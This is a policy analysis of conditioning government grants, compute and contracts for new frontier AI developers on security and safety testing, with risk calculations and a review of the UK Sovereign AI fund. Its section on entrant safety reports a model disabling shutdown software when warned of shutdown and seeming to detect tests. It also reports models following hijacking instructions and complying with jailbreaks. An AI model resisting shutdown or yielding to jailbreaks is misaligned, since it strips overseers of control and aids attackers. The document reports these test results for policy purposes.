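# Attaching safety and security conditions to public support for new frontier AI developers

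## What conditional public support is and who proposes it for AI

Conditional public support is help that a government gives a company on condition that it does or avoids certain things. The help may be a grant, a purchase of shares, computing time, land or a contract. In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) give the example of South Korea and Taiwan, which tied credit subsidies and tax incentives to export targets in the 1960s. Several governments now offer help to companies that build advanced AI, partly so that the most capable systems do not all come from a handful of firms. Few people have written directly about the newer question of whether such help can also make new developers secure their models, test them and act on the results.

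### Frontier models, weights and evaluations

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An entrant is a developer that is trying to reach that level but is not yet an established leader. There is no settled threshold for which models count as frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A bill from US Senator Mark Warner would instead cover any model that performs well on tasks posing serious risks to national security or public safety, or that someone could modify to do so, according to the law firm King & Spalding's briefing *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

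Training is expensive because of how these models learn. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, reports that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power ("compute") used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year.

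Public programmes are small by comparison. The UK government's Sovereign AI fund offers a startup up to 1 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour of work by one AI chip). The largest known AI data centre, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, could do roughly that much work in forty minutes. Support of this size can be enough for an entrant's early research, but not for a frontier model. A government that covers a small part of a company's costs also has limited power to set conditions.

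Theft of model weights matters so much because whoever copies them can run the model without paying for any of the training. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes, though, that the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and a thief has trouble moving them out of a data centre unnoticed. Guarding the weights is a matter of security, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as protecting the AI system and what surrounds it from unauthorised access, theft, manipulation or disruption. It defines safety separately, as the system functioning without causing significant harm, whether through accident or misuse, and a company can be good at one and bad at the other.

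A safety evaluation is a structured test for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards. Testers might check whether a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, or how easily a user can talk it past its own refusals. Such results have changed what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out help to novice weapon-makers. However, CADE's summary of that report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, notes that tests before release do not always predict behaviour afterwards.

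### Why governments might want more developers, and why they might worry

One argument for helping entrants is that a market with few suppliers may fail all at once. If companies use the same internet data, the same network design and similar feedback from human raters, a flaw in one model may turn up in the others. The evidence comes mostly from wrong answers on tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *The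 Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that models that all fail on hard items will look alike even if nothing connects them, so "excess" agreement depends on the baseline. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, partly controlled for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the remaining models to estimate how strongly each question attracts a particular wrong answer. The models still agreed more than this baseline predicted. They also compressed the models' writings in pairs to measure how much structure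 the texts shared beyond character frequencies. Pairs that shared the least structure had about half the excess agreement of pairs that shared the most (0.086 versus 0.167, where 0 is chance).

These findings imply that funding another company adds little variety if it builds its model the way the leaders do. But none of the studies measured safeguard failures, so it is still an inference that models that make the same exam errors also share safety flaws.

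An entrant may also add risk. If its security is poor, thieves can steal a dangerous model from it, however careful its rivals are. If it skips its tests, it can release a dangerous model, and it cannot recall the weights once it publishes them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argued in 2025 that even the leading companies underinvest in security because they are racing each other, and a firm that paid for protection against state-backed hackers would risk falling behind. An entrant usually has less money and is further behind. Whether the variety it brings is worth the added risk depends on how similar the developers' failures are and how poor the weakest developer's security and testing are.

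### What counts as a condition

Mazzucato and Rodrik define conditionality fairly narrowly. In return for a government benefit, the firm must change its behaviour to meet a public objective, and doing more of what the subsidy pays for does not count. An export subsidy that raises exports is only an incentive, but it becomes conditional if the exporter must also train its workers, for example. Similarly, free computing time that yields a larger model is a plain subsidy unless the developer must also keep the weights in a secure facility. Rules on who may apply are a borderline case because only some of them affect behaviour. A rule that admits only firms with a certified security programme may lead a firm to build one, but a cap on company size does not change what any firm does.

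The two economists distinguish conditions that a government can check before it pays from those that depend on later behaviour. A finer division is useful for AI because a model may become dangerous late in a project and will remain dangerous after the funding ends. The programmes in the middle column come from the economists' sample, and the AI counterparts are illustrative.

| Type of condition | Example from industrial policy | Possible counterpart for an AI entrant |
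|---|---|---|
| Eligibility before the award | Bidders for Scottish offshore wind leases had to state their planned supply-chain spending | The application includes a security plan |
| Conduct during the award | Firms with Israeli research grants must carry out the project themselves | The developer trains only in a data centre of a stated security level |
| Results to be reached | The German state bank KfW cancels part of a loan once the finished building meets an energy standard | The next instalment depends on passing an outside security test |
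| Limits that outlast the award | The US CHIPS Act restricts recipients' expansion of chip production in countries of concern | The developer may not hand the weights to unvetted parties later |

Mazzucato and Rodrik's own taxonomy cuts across these stages. It has four dimensions, and one is the kind of behaviour at which a condition aims:

- **Access** to the product: AstraZeneca committed to supply its Covid-19 vaccine without profit.
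- **Directionality**, a push towards a social goal: KfW rewards energy-saving buildings.
- **Profit-sharing**: Israeli grant recipients pay royalties if the product makes money.
- **Reinvestment**: chip makers under the CHIPS Act commit to training workers.

Safety and security conditions belong under directionality, although the nearest precedent in the sample is an Israeli rule that bars firms from transferring know-how from funded research to third parties.

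Another dimension is whether the terms are fixed, like KfW's building standards, or negotiable, like the conditions that the US energy research agency ARPA-E works out with its awardees as projects develop. The taxonomy also covers how the two sides share risks and rewards. Under Germany's carbon contracts for heavy industry, companies pay subsidies back once clean production becomes cheaper than conventional production. The final dimension is whether compliance can be measured. Under the Scottish scheme, for example, a developer that spends less than 25% of what it promised does not get its final lease.

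The taxonomy is descriptive and was not an attempt to establish which kinds of condition work. Venugopalan, reviewing the 2026 journal version for Harvard's Reimagining the Economy Project, concludes from the case histories that conditions succeed where they are clear and the state can monitor and enforce them. This is plausible, but there are only a handful of cases. The economists' own advice is more directly relevant to design. They warn that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation, and advise governments to set a clear goal while leaving the method open.

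### Who asks for conditions, and on what

The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* has the longest list of conditions for AI. The institute, a critic of the large technology companies, wants Congress to attach binding terms to all federal grants, loans, tax breaks and fast-tracked permits for data centres. Recipients could not buy back shares, and their executives could not earn more than $5 million until comprehensive regulation was in place. They would also have to run on renewable power at all hours, pay at least a living wage and report their water and energy use monthly. Companies that broke the terms would automatically repay money in proportion to the breach, with compliance judged from independent data. This enforcement scheme would suit safety conditions well, but the list has no conditions on the models inside the data centres,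 such as protecting their weights or testing them for dangerous abilities.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* covers competitive grants, in which a federal agency picks the winners and can set its own terms. It recommends that applicants disclose how they plan to use AI, and that agencies assess the risks before an award, put AI experts on review boards and monitor projects afterwards. Agencies with the authority to do so would cut off or reclaim money from repeat offenders. The recommendations address faulty or abusive use of AI, as in one case where officials used a federal grant meant to protect public housing residents to buy facial recognition cameras, then used the cameras to surveil and evict residents. Such rules could cover a developer training a frontier model if it won a grant, but they are not aimed at such developers.

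*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts about schemes that use government funds to give people computing power. Its third recommendation is to explore conditions on access, which could include safety testing and a requirement that users share their trained models. The study mentions safety testing in a single sentence and leaves the details to regulators and standards bodies. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) calls for open licences as a condition of public support, under the slogan "public money, public AI".

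Openness of this kind does little harm for most models and spreads the benefit of public spending. But if a model substantially helps attackers, a developer required to publish its weights could not also protect them. IFP makes this distinction, favouring public backing for open models in general but secrecy for those whose abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology give attackers an advantage.

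IFP is also the main exception to the general neglect of weight security. It proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would speed up permits and unlock finance for power plants, and AI and computing firms would in return commit to security that can withstand attacks by foreign states. The starting point would be existing federal standards, but these do not fully cover AI, so officials would also help builders directly with tasks such as screening staff and testing defences. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a similar bargain among its options for sharing costs, in which the government would make purchase commitments tied to verified security levels. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would make access to the newest chips depend on accepting oversight, including sharing safety test results.

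IFP's zones, however, are for computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI describes today's largest AI data centres as approaching one gigawatt, so the established leaders would qualify long before a new entrant. In Congress, public support and security requirements are still handled separately, as in Senator Warner's package. According to King & Spalding, one of his bills would reserve a tax write-off for AI data centres with a green-building certificate. Another would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models before release, and would enforce this with fines.

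### The case for few strings

Many observers of the CHIPS Act would prefer fewer conditions. When the Commerce Department asked chip makers for childcare plans, the economist Anne Krueger (2023) called the eligibility criteria excessive. American Compass' *The White House is discrediting its promotion of domestic semiconductor production* also objected, despite favouring state support for chip making. Critics in the Washington Examiner's *Biden requirements could undercut bipartisan chip subsidies meant to counter China* feared that the terms would raise building costs enough to defeat the purpose of the subsidy. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that the factories needed more workers and the workers needed childcare. She was arguing that the condition served the programme's own goal, and a security condition on AI funding would need a similar defence.

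Luuk Schmitz's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* describes the drawbacks of conditional support, using evidence from the European Union's Important Projects of Common European Interest, a scheme through which member states may subsidise strategic industries. The scheme has allocated more than €37 billion since 2018, but approval has routinely taken four to five years, and 14 of the 27 member states have never taken part. Schmitz argues that the amount of paperwork favours firms with large administrative departments. Some firms also avoid the rules for recovering subsidies by keeping projects just under the €50 million threshold. This evidence comes from a system built around EU competition law, so a lighter scheme might not have all the same faults.

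Governments that back AI companies have mostly kept their terms light. The UK's Sovereign AI fund invests up to £10 million at a time on "market terms". Its early investments include Ineffable Intelligence, which the technology secretary described as working "at the very frontier of AI" (Global Government Forum, *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*, 2026). In Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, the terms for companies that take its equity or computing time are due diligence and compliance with applicable law, including copyright law. Chen's *The Big AI State* (2026) describes a US administration that runs massive government projects for AI while ordering agencies to weaken environmental and permitting rules.

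Schmitz would keep conditions but set firm requirements at the outset only where the relevant facts are stable and measurable. Where the technology is uncertain, he would use milestones and later review. He also observes that conditions with a geopolitical purpose, such as limits on where technology may travel, tend to keep political support longer than social ones. By those standards, a condition to protect weights from foreign theft is easier to write and sustain than one on safety evaluation. Evaluation methods are still changing, so milestones that the funder can revise suit them better.

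## Does another developer lower or raise the risk?

On safety grounds, publicly funding a new developer is worthwhile only if the variety it brings removes more risk than accidents at the developer and thefts from it add. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, but a simple calculation shows which matter most.

### Two hazards and a break-even point

Let p<sub>i</sub> be the chance that developer i causes serious harm within some fixed period, say five years, because it releases a dangerous model or because a thief takes its weights. If these events are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is:

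1 − ∏(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", and each factor (1 − p<sub>i</sub>) is the chance that one developer gets through the period without causing harm. If four developers each have a 2% chance of causing harm, the total risk is 7.8%. Adding a fifth at 2% raises it to 9.6%, while adding a fifth at 10% instead raises it to 17.0%. These percentages and those that follow are illustrative.

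The other hazard is a failure that all existing developers share, such as a trick that gets past the safeguards of every model trained in the usual way. The entrant reduces this risk by q × d × e, where q is the chance of such a failure, d is the chance that the entrant avoids it, and e is the chance that avoiding it prevents the harm. If q is 10%, d is 30% and e is 50%, the risk falls by 1.5 percentage points.

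But the entrant also adds its own risk, multiplied by 0.92, the chance that none of the other four has already caused harm. The risk added equals the risk removed when the entrant's own risk is about 1.6%. So an entrant as careful as the four leaders, at 2%, would add slightly more risk (1.8 points) than it removes. Adding the two hazards ignores the small chance that both occur, but accounting for it leaves the break-even at 1.6%.

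The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Entrant's benefit (points) | Highest entrant risk that still breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| Shared failure less likely (q = 5%) | 0.75 | 0.8% |
| Shared failure more likely (q = 20%) | 3.0 | 3.3% |
| Entrant resembles the leaders (d = 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Entrant is very different (d = 0.6) | 3.0 | 3.3% |
| Escape rarely helps (e = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.3% |
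| Escape usually helps (e = 0.9) | 2.7 | 2.9% |
| Existing developers at 5% each | 1.5 | 1.8% |
| Shared failure does five times the harm | 7.5 (weighted) | 8.1% |
| Accident at the entrant does half the harm | 1.5 | 3.3% |

The answer depends heavily on how severe each kind of harm would be. Someone who thinks a failure across all leading models would be far worse than the theft of one can accept a fairly risky new developer.

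The value of e depends on the type of failure. If hospitals and banks rely on models that all break in the same way, they can switch to the entrant's model while the other developers fix theirs. But if a flaw lets criminals get help with a weapon, one unaffected model is little use, because the criminals will choose an affected one. Even with ordinary mistakes, users must be able to tell which model to trust. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

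The calculation also assumes that the entrant would not exist without support. Suppose instead that a company would reach the frontier anyway with a risk of 10%, and a funder's terms would reduce this to 5%. Total risk would fall by 4.6 points, even though 5% is well above the break-even level. A funder therefore needs to estimate what the company would do without the money.

### One careless developer among several

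The idea of a weak link comes from the economics of public goods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasted goods whose supply equals the smallest individual contribution with goods whose supply equals the largest. His example of the first kind was a low island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall, and everyone's protection depends on the lowest stretch. Theft and accidents resemble this case. The benefit of another developer is closer to a "best shot", since one unaffected developer may be enough.

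Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weak links. Residents who neglect their part of the flood wall get flooded too, so they are less tempted to rely on others. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed this prediction. The result is less reassuring for AI, because a developer whose weights are stolen may bear only a small part of the harm that the thieves do with them.

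Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the theory to computer security. In the model, each agent weighs the value of a working system against the cost of its own effort, and the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability. If costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include an agent with very high costs, so reliability falls as the group grows. If all agents are identical, their number makes no difference. This suggests a funder should worry less about the number of developers than about how far the worst one falls below the rest.

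Varian also found that in the weakest-link case, making agents pay for any failure does not generally produce the right effort, but charging only those who fall short of a set standard of care can do so. This is an argument for writing a minimum level of security into an award instead of relying on lawsuits after a theft.

The weakest-link rule only partly fits AI developers. Taken literally, it would put the total risk from four developers at 2%, and a fifth at 2% would add nothing. That is reasonable if a single thief wants any frontier model and tries only the easiest target. But accidents add up across developers, so the product formula suits them better. Brooks also objects, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, that a worried islander can build a wall around their own land. Similarly, software companies can fix the flaws a stolen model would exploit, so the worst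 developer does not determine everybody's safety.

### How an entrant may change its rivals

The calculation so far keeps each leader's risk fixed at 2%. That risk may rise if a new competitor pushes the leaders to hurry. If it rose to 2.4% for each of the four, the increase alone would cancel the entrant's 1.5-point benefit, even if the entrant were perfectly safe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the chance that it avoids disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety do. All teams mind losing to a rival equally, and h measures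 how much, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as they would mind a disaster).

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(hn), or zero when μ is at least hn. With h = 1 and μ = 2, four teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five face 60%. The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At h = 0.5, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 68% to 72% if μ = 1, but lowers it from 0.60% to 0.52% if μ = 6.

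When every team knows every other team's capability, how careful the leader is about safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team. A subsidised entrant would therefore make the leader less careful if it nearly caught up, but not if it stayed far behind, so the risk would grow as the programme succeeded.

The model assumes that there is one winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that no law or funder enforces a minimum level of safety. Real developers release models repeatedly and can all cause harm. Still, there is some evidence of the competitive pressure it describes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous thresholds. Some of them now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. These companies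 were already competing with each other, so it is hard to say how much one more rival would add to the pressure.

### What variety is worth

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, gave a formal reason to value independent systems. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the next name on the same list instead of an independent evaluation. They proved that, at some levels of accuracy, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

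The proof requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions are plausible for hiring, but the model concerns firms competing for scarce candidates under normal conditions. It doesn't include a sudden failure of every system, so it provides little evidence about q or e.

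The loss in such markets is also limited. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing selfishly still achieve at least half the best possible total value. This holds for any number of firms, provided that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can violate this condition without limit, there is no limit on the loss either. A hidden safety flaw in every model is closer to this unlimited case.

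Variety also does not always require another company. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that one shared system could combine the information in several different systems and do as well or better. A government could, for instance, pay an existing developer to build a second model using a different method and keep it in a facility that is already secure.

A new developer may add less variety than expected, because its models may make the same mistakes as existing ones. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although they knew of no public link between the two. They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared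 with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen applicants independently.

Copying is one possible cause of such similarity. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. An entrant that trains on a rival's outputs saves money but may inherit the rival's flaws. A funder paying for variety should ask where the training data comes from.

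### Are entrants less safe today?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison of developers' practices. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Each company's overall score is the average of its six grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

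| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

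The top three companies average 2.3 and the other six average 0.75. Lack of money cannot fully explain the gap, because Meta and Alibaba are among the six. The scores also partly reflect openness, since the panel worked mainly from public information and all three companies with an F ignored the survey. The institute could not assess how well any company protects its weights, because companies rarely disclose this. The grades suggest that challengers are more careless than the leaders, but they are not enough to estimate p.

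In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading US models to follow malicious instructions designed to derail them. With a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get past safeguards), the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

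CAISI's next two evaluations of Chinese models did not cover safeguards. In late 2025 it tested the abilities and censorship of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. In spring 2026 it tested the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

More recent results are mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and that it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on browser software with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, whereas the US models had their public safeguards switched on, including any separate filters. The comparison is still fair for misuse, because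 anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters.

Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, had similar gaps. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But it was less capable than the leading US models. Across 41 tasks based on known browser flaws, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, and it finished one attempt in ten. Misuse of an entrant's model may therefore do less damage at first, but a programme that helps the entrant catch up will gradually remove that advantage.

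Chinese testers have also found both progress and gaps in safety. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by the Beijing group Fangcun AI. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several safety tests. But when warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, a figure that fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. It often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

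These tests mostly concern established Chinese companies, partly because the US government has directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. There is little comparable evidence on the young Western companies that new public funds are likely to support, and Mistral's low grade reflects its published practices more than direct tests of its security.

### How conditions change the calculation

If conditions cut an entrant's risk from 10% to 2%, the total risk from accidents and theft would fall by 7.4 points, from 17.0% to 9.6%. If the same conditions also made the entrant so similar to the leaders that d fell to zero, the loss would be only 1.5 points. On these numbers, a funder should care much more about an entrant's security and testing than about its originality, as long as the cost of compliance does not keep the entrant out.

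If every developer must use the same safeguards and pass the same tests, they may all miss the same flaw. Identical conditions could therefore raise q as well as lower d. Shared public infrastructure can have the same effect. An increase in q from 10% to 20% would outweigh the 7.4 points gained from a safer entrant. A funder can reduce this danger by specifying the result, such as weights that a particular class of attacker cannot steal, and letting the developer choose the method. It can also send testers with different methods to different companies.

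## Choosing between grants, equity, compute, land and contracts

To enforce a condition, a government must be able to detect a breach and then withhold something the developer still wants. How well it can do this depends on when the developer receives the support, whether officials can see how the developer uses it, how quickly they can withdraw it, and whether the developer could get the same help elsewhere.

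### The hold that each form gives

A cash grant paid upfront gives the funder the least leverage over the developer. Money is interchangeable, so the developer can spend the grant on things it would have bought anyway, and the funder sees only the accounts. Paying in instalments helps because the funder can withhold the next payment.

Computing time on a public machine gives the government much more leverage over the developer. The developer receives it hour by hour, and the operator can see how many chips each account is using and cut an account off at once. But the operator cannot tell from chip use whether the model in training is dangerous, and the government loses this leverage when the developer copies the weights to another machine.

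| Form of support | When the developer gets the value | What officials can observe | How fast they can stop | The developer's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | At the start or in instalments | Accounts and progress reports | At the next instalment | Investors and lenders |
| Equity | When the state buys the shares | Whatever the shareholder agreement opens to them | Slowly, by voting or selling | Other investors |
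| Time on a public computer | Hour by hour | Accounts, chips in use, running time | Within minutes | Commercial cloud |
| Credits for a private cloud | As the developer runs up its bill | Bills, and what the cloud company passes on | At the next bill | Paying full price |
| Land and permits | Over decades | The building and its power use | Slowly, through the courts | Private sites, often with a longer wait for power |
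| Contract | As the developer delivers work | The product and the tests in the contract | At the next milestone | Other customers |

The details of an agreement can change these tendencies. For example, a government normally pays for contracted work on delivery, but Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) offers upfront payments to small companies with cash-flow problems. Most contracts under that scheme should be worth £1–3 million. Paying early helps entrants take part, but leaves the government with less to withhold. A contract also governs the product the government buys, and may not cover the developer's other models.

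### The participation test

A developer will accept conditional support only if:

B > C + F

B is what the support is worth to the developer, C is the extra cost of complying, and F is the value of the freedom it gives up, such as the option to release a model before testing is complete.

B can differ from what the government spends. If a company could buy the same computing time commercially, the award is worth the money it saves. If the company cannot raise the money or find the chips, the award may be worth more, because the company could not train the model without it. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) describes smaller startups as getting crowded out of the race for computing power. C covers only additional spending, so it is low for a developer that already has good security.

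Suppose a government offers an entrant 50 million GPU-hours in five equal tranches. At $2 per GPU-hour, the award is worth $100 million, and meeting the security and testing conditions costs the developer $18 million. The award would keep about 5,700 chips running continuously for a year. If each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100, the total is about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a little below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for extra scrutiny in many proposals.

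The developer comes out ahead if the freedom it gives up is worth less than $82 million. A startup that doesn't have a product yet loses little by waiting for test results, so it will probably accept. A company that expects its next model to earn $10 million a day would lose more than $82 million from a nine-day delay. It can also pay for its own chips, so it will agree only to conditions that cost it little, which are often things it already does.

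An award of a fixed size gives less leverage as training costs grow. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, an award that covers 20% of a frontier training run today would cover less than 6% of one a year from now.

The test also affects which developers take part. Careless companies are the most likely to refuse because they have the most to change, while careful companies accept because they would spend little extra. Every recipient could therefore comply even though the programme had very little effect. To avoid this, a funder needs to know what applicants were doing before they applied, and to offer enough that those with poor security still want the award.

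A developer faces the same choice again at each tranche. The table assumes that it spends the $18 million evenly over the project.

| Tranches received | Support still to come | Compliance cost still to come | Most that the remaining freedom can be worth before the developer walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $18.0m | $82.0m |
| 1 | $80m | $14.4m | $65.6m |
| 2 | $60m | $10.8m | $49.2m |
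| 3 | $40m | $7.2m | $32.8m |
| 4 | $20m | $3.6m | $16.4m |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The funder's hold over the developer shrinks as the model nears completion, which is when its weights become worth stealing and the developer is most eager to release it. Making the last tranches larger would help, as would requiring the developer to build its defences before the first tranche, because it could then no longer avoid that expense by quitting. But the developer cannot pay guards or auditors with computing time, so it would need to find most of the $18 million in cash elsewhere.

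### The UK's Sovereign AI fund

The UK's £500 million Sovereign AI fund uses most of these forms of support. When it launched in April 2026, it made its first equity investment, in Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of chips work together. Six other startups received time on the AI Research Resource, the country's network of public supercomputers, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Two of the six are Cosine, which trains coding agents for defence and other sensitive industries, and Twig Bio, which is building a model that designs microbes for manufacturing. These companies are small, but software and biology are fields where a capable model could help an attacker.

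The fund also obtained a right of first refusal from some of the six, which lets it invest before they turn to other investors. This lets the public share in the gains if a startup does well, but does not affect how the company trains or secures its models. The fund could seek to add safety and security terms when making a later investment, although a successful startup would by then have plenty of other offers.

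Startups have asked the fund for more computing time than the entire national resource could provide in a year. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in its first three months. The average was about 335,000 hours per application, against a maximum of 1 million per startup. The fund responded by doubling the computing time available to startups. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) puts the national resource at just over 5,500 GPUs, which could supply about 48 million hours in a year if they ran constantly. Startups share these GPUs with academic researchers.

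Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* values the original startup allocation at around £20 million a year. At $2 (roughly £1.50) an hour, this would buy about 13 million GPU-hours, and doubling the allocation would bring that to about 27 million. With so many applicants, the government could reject any that refused a security condition and still allocate every hour. But people ask for more of something when it is free, so the 67 million hours requested overstate how much applicants would give up for access.

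The size of each award limits the conditions the fund can attach to it. At about $2 per GPU-hour, one million GPU-hours is worth about $2 million, and a startup would not take on $18 million of security work to get it. It might agree to keep its weights in an approved facility, or to let government testers try the model before release.

The Sovereign AI fund's published criteria are strategic relevance to the UK, technical quality and ambition, the path to growth, and the need for computing power. They do not include safety, although the fund's materials list "trust & assurance" as a field in which it wants to support companies. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), a separate route to the same supercomputers, scores applicants on how they will manage "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations". It offered researchers and companies between 50,000 and 1.4 million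 GPU-hours per project. Adding a similar question to the startup scheme would be easy, but a good answer does not show that a company's defences work.

The fund already pays more in return for stricter terms in another of its schemes. Sovereign AI (2026) offers grants for datasets and automated laboratories, ordinarily covering up to half the cost of a commercial project. It will consider up to 70% if the project could not go ahead otherwise, the higher share is the minimum it needs, and it benefits others through "broad enforceable access". A compute programme could similarly give more hours to developers that accept a higher level of security.

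### What the access terms say about models and weights

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* govern use of Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the UK network. They do not require users to test models for dangerous abilities or set a security level for model weights, though several general clauses could apply to both testing and weight security.

Users must secure their "Material" appropriately, which includes results computed on the machine. This covers model weights, but the terms do not explain what level of protection is appropriate. Another clause allows users to send and receive data only from locations approved by the university or the research funder UKRI. This may be the most useful clause against theft, because it limits where a user can move the weights. The university promises to take reasonable steps against loss or corruption and generally limits its liability to £1,000.

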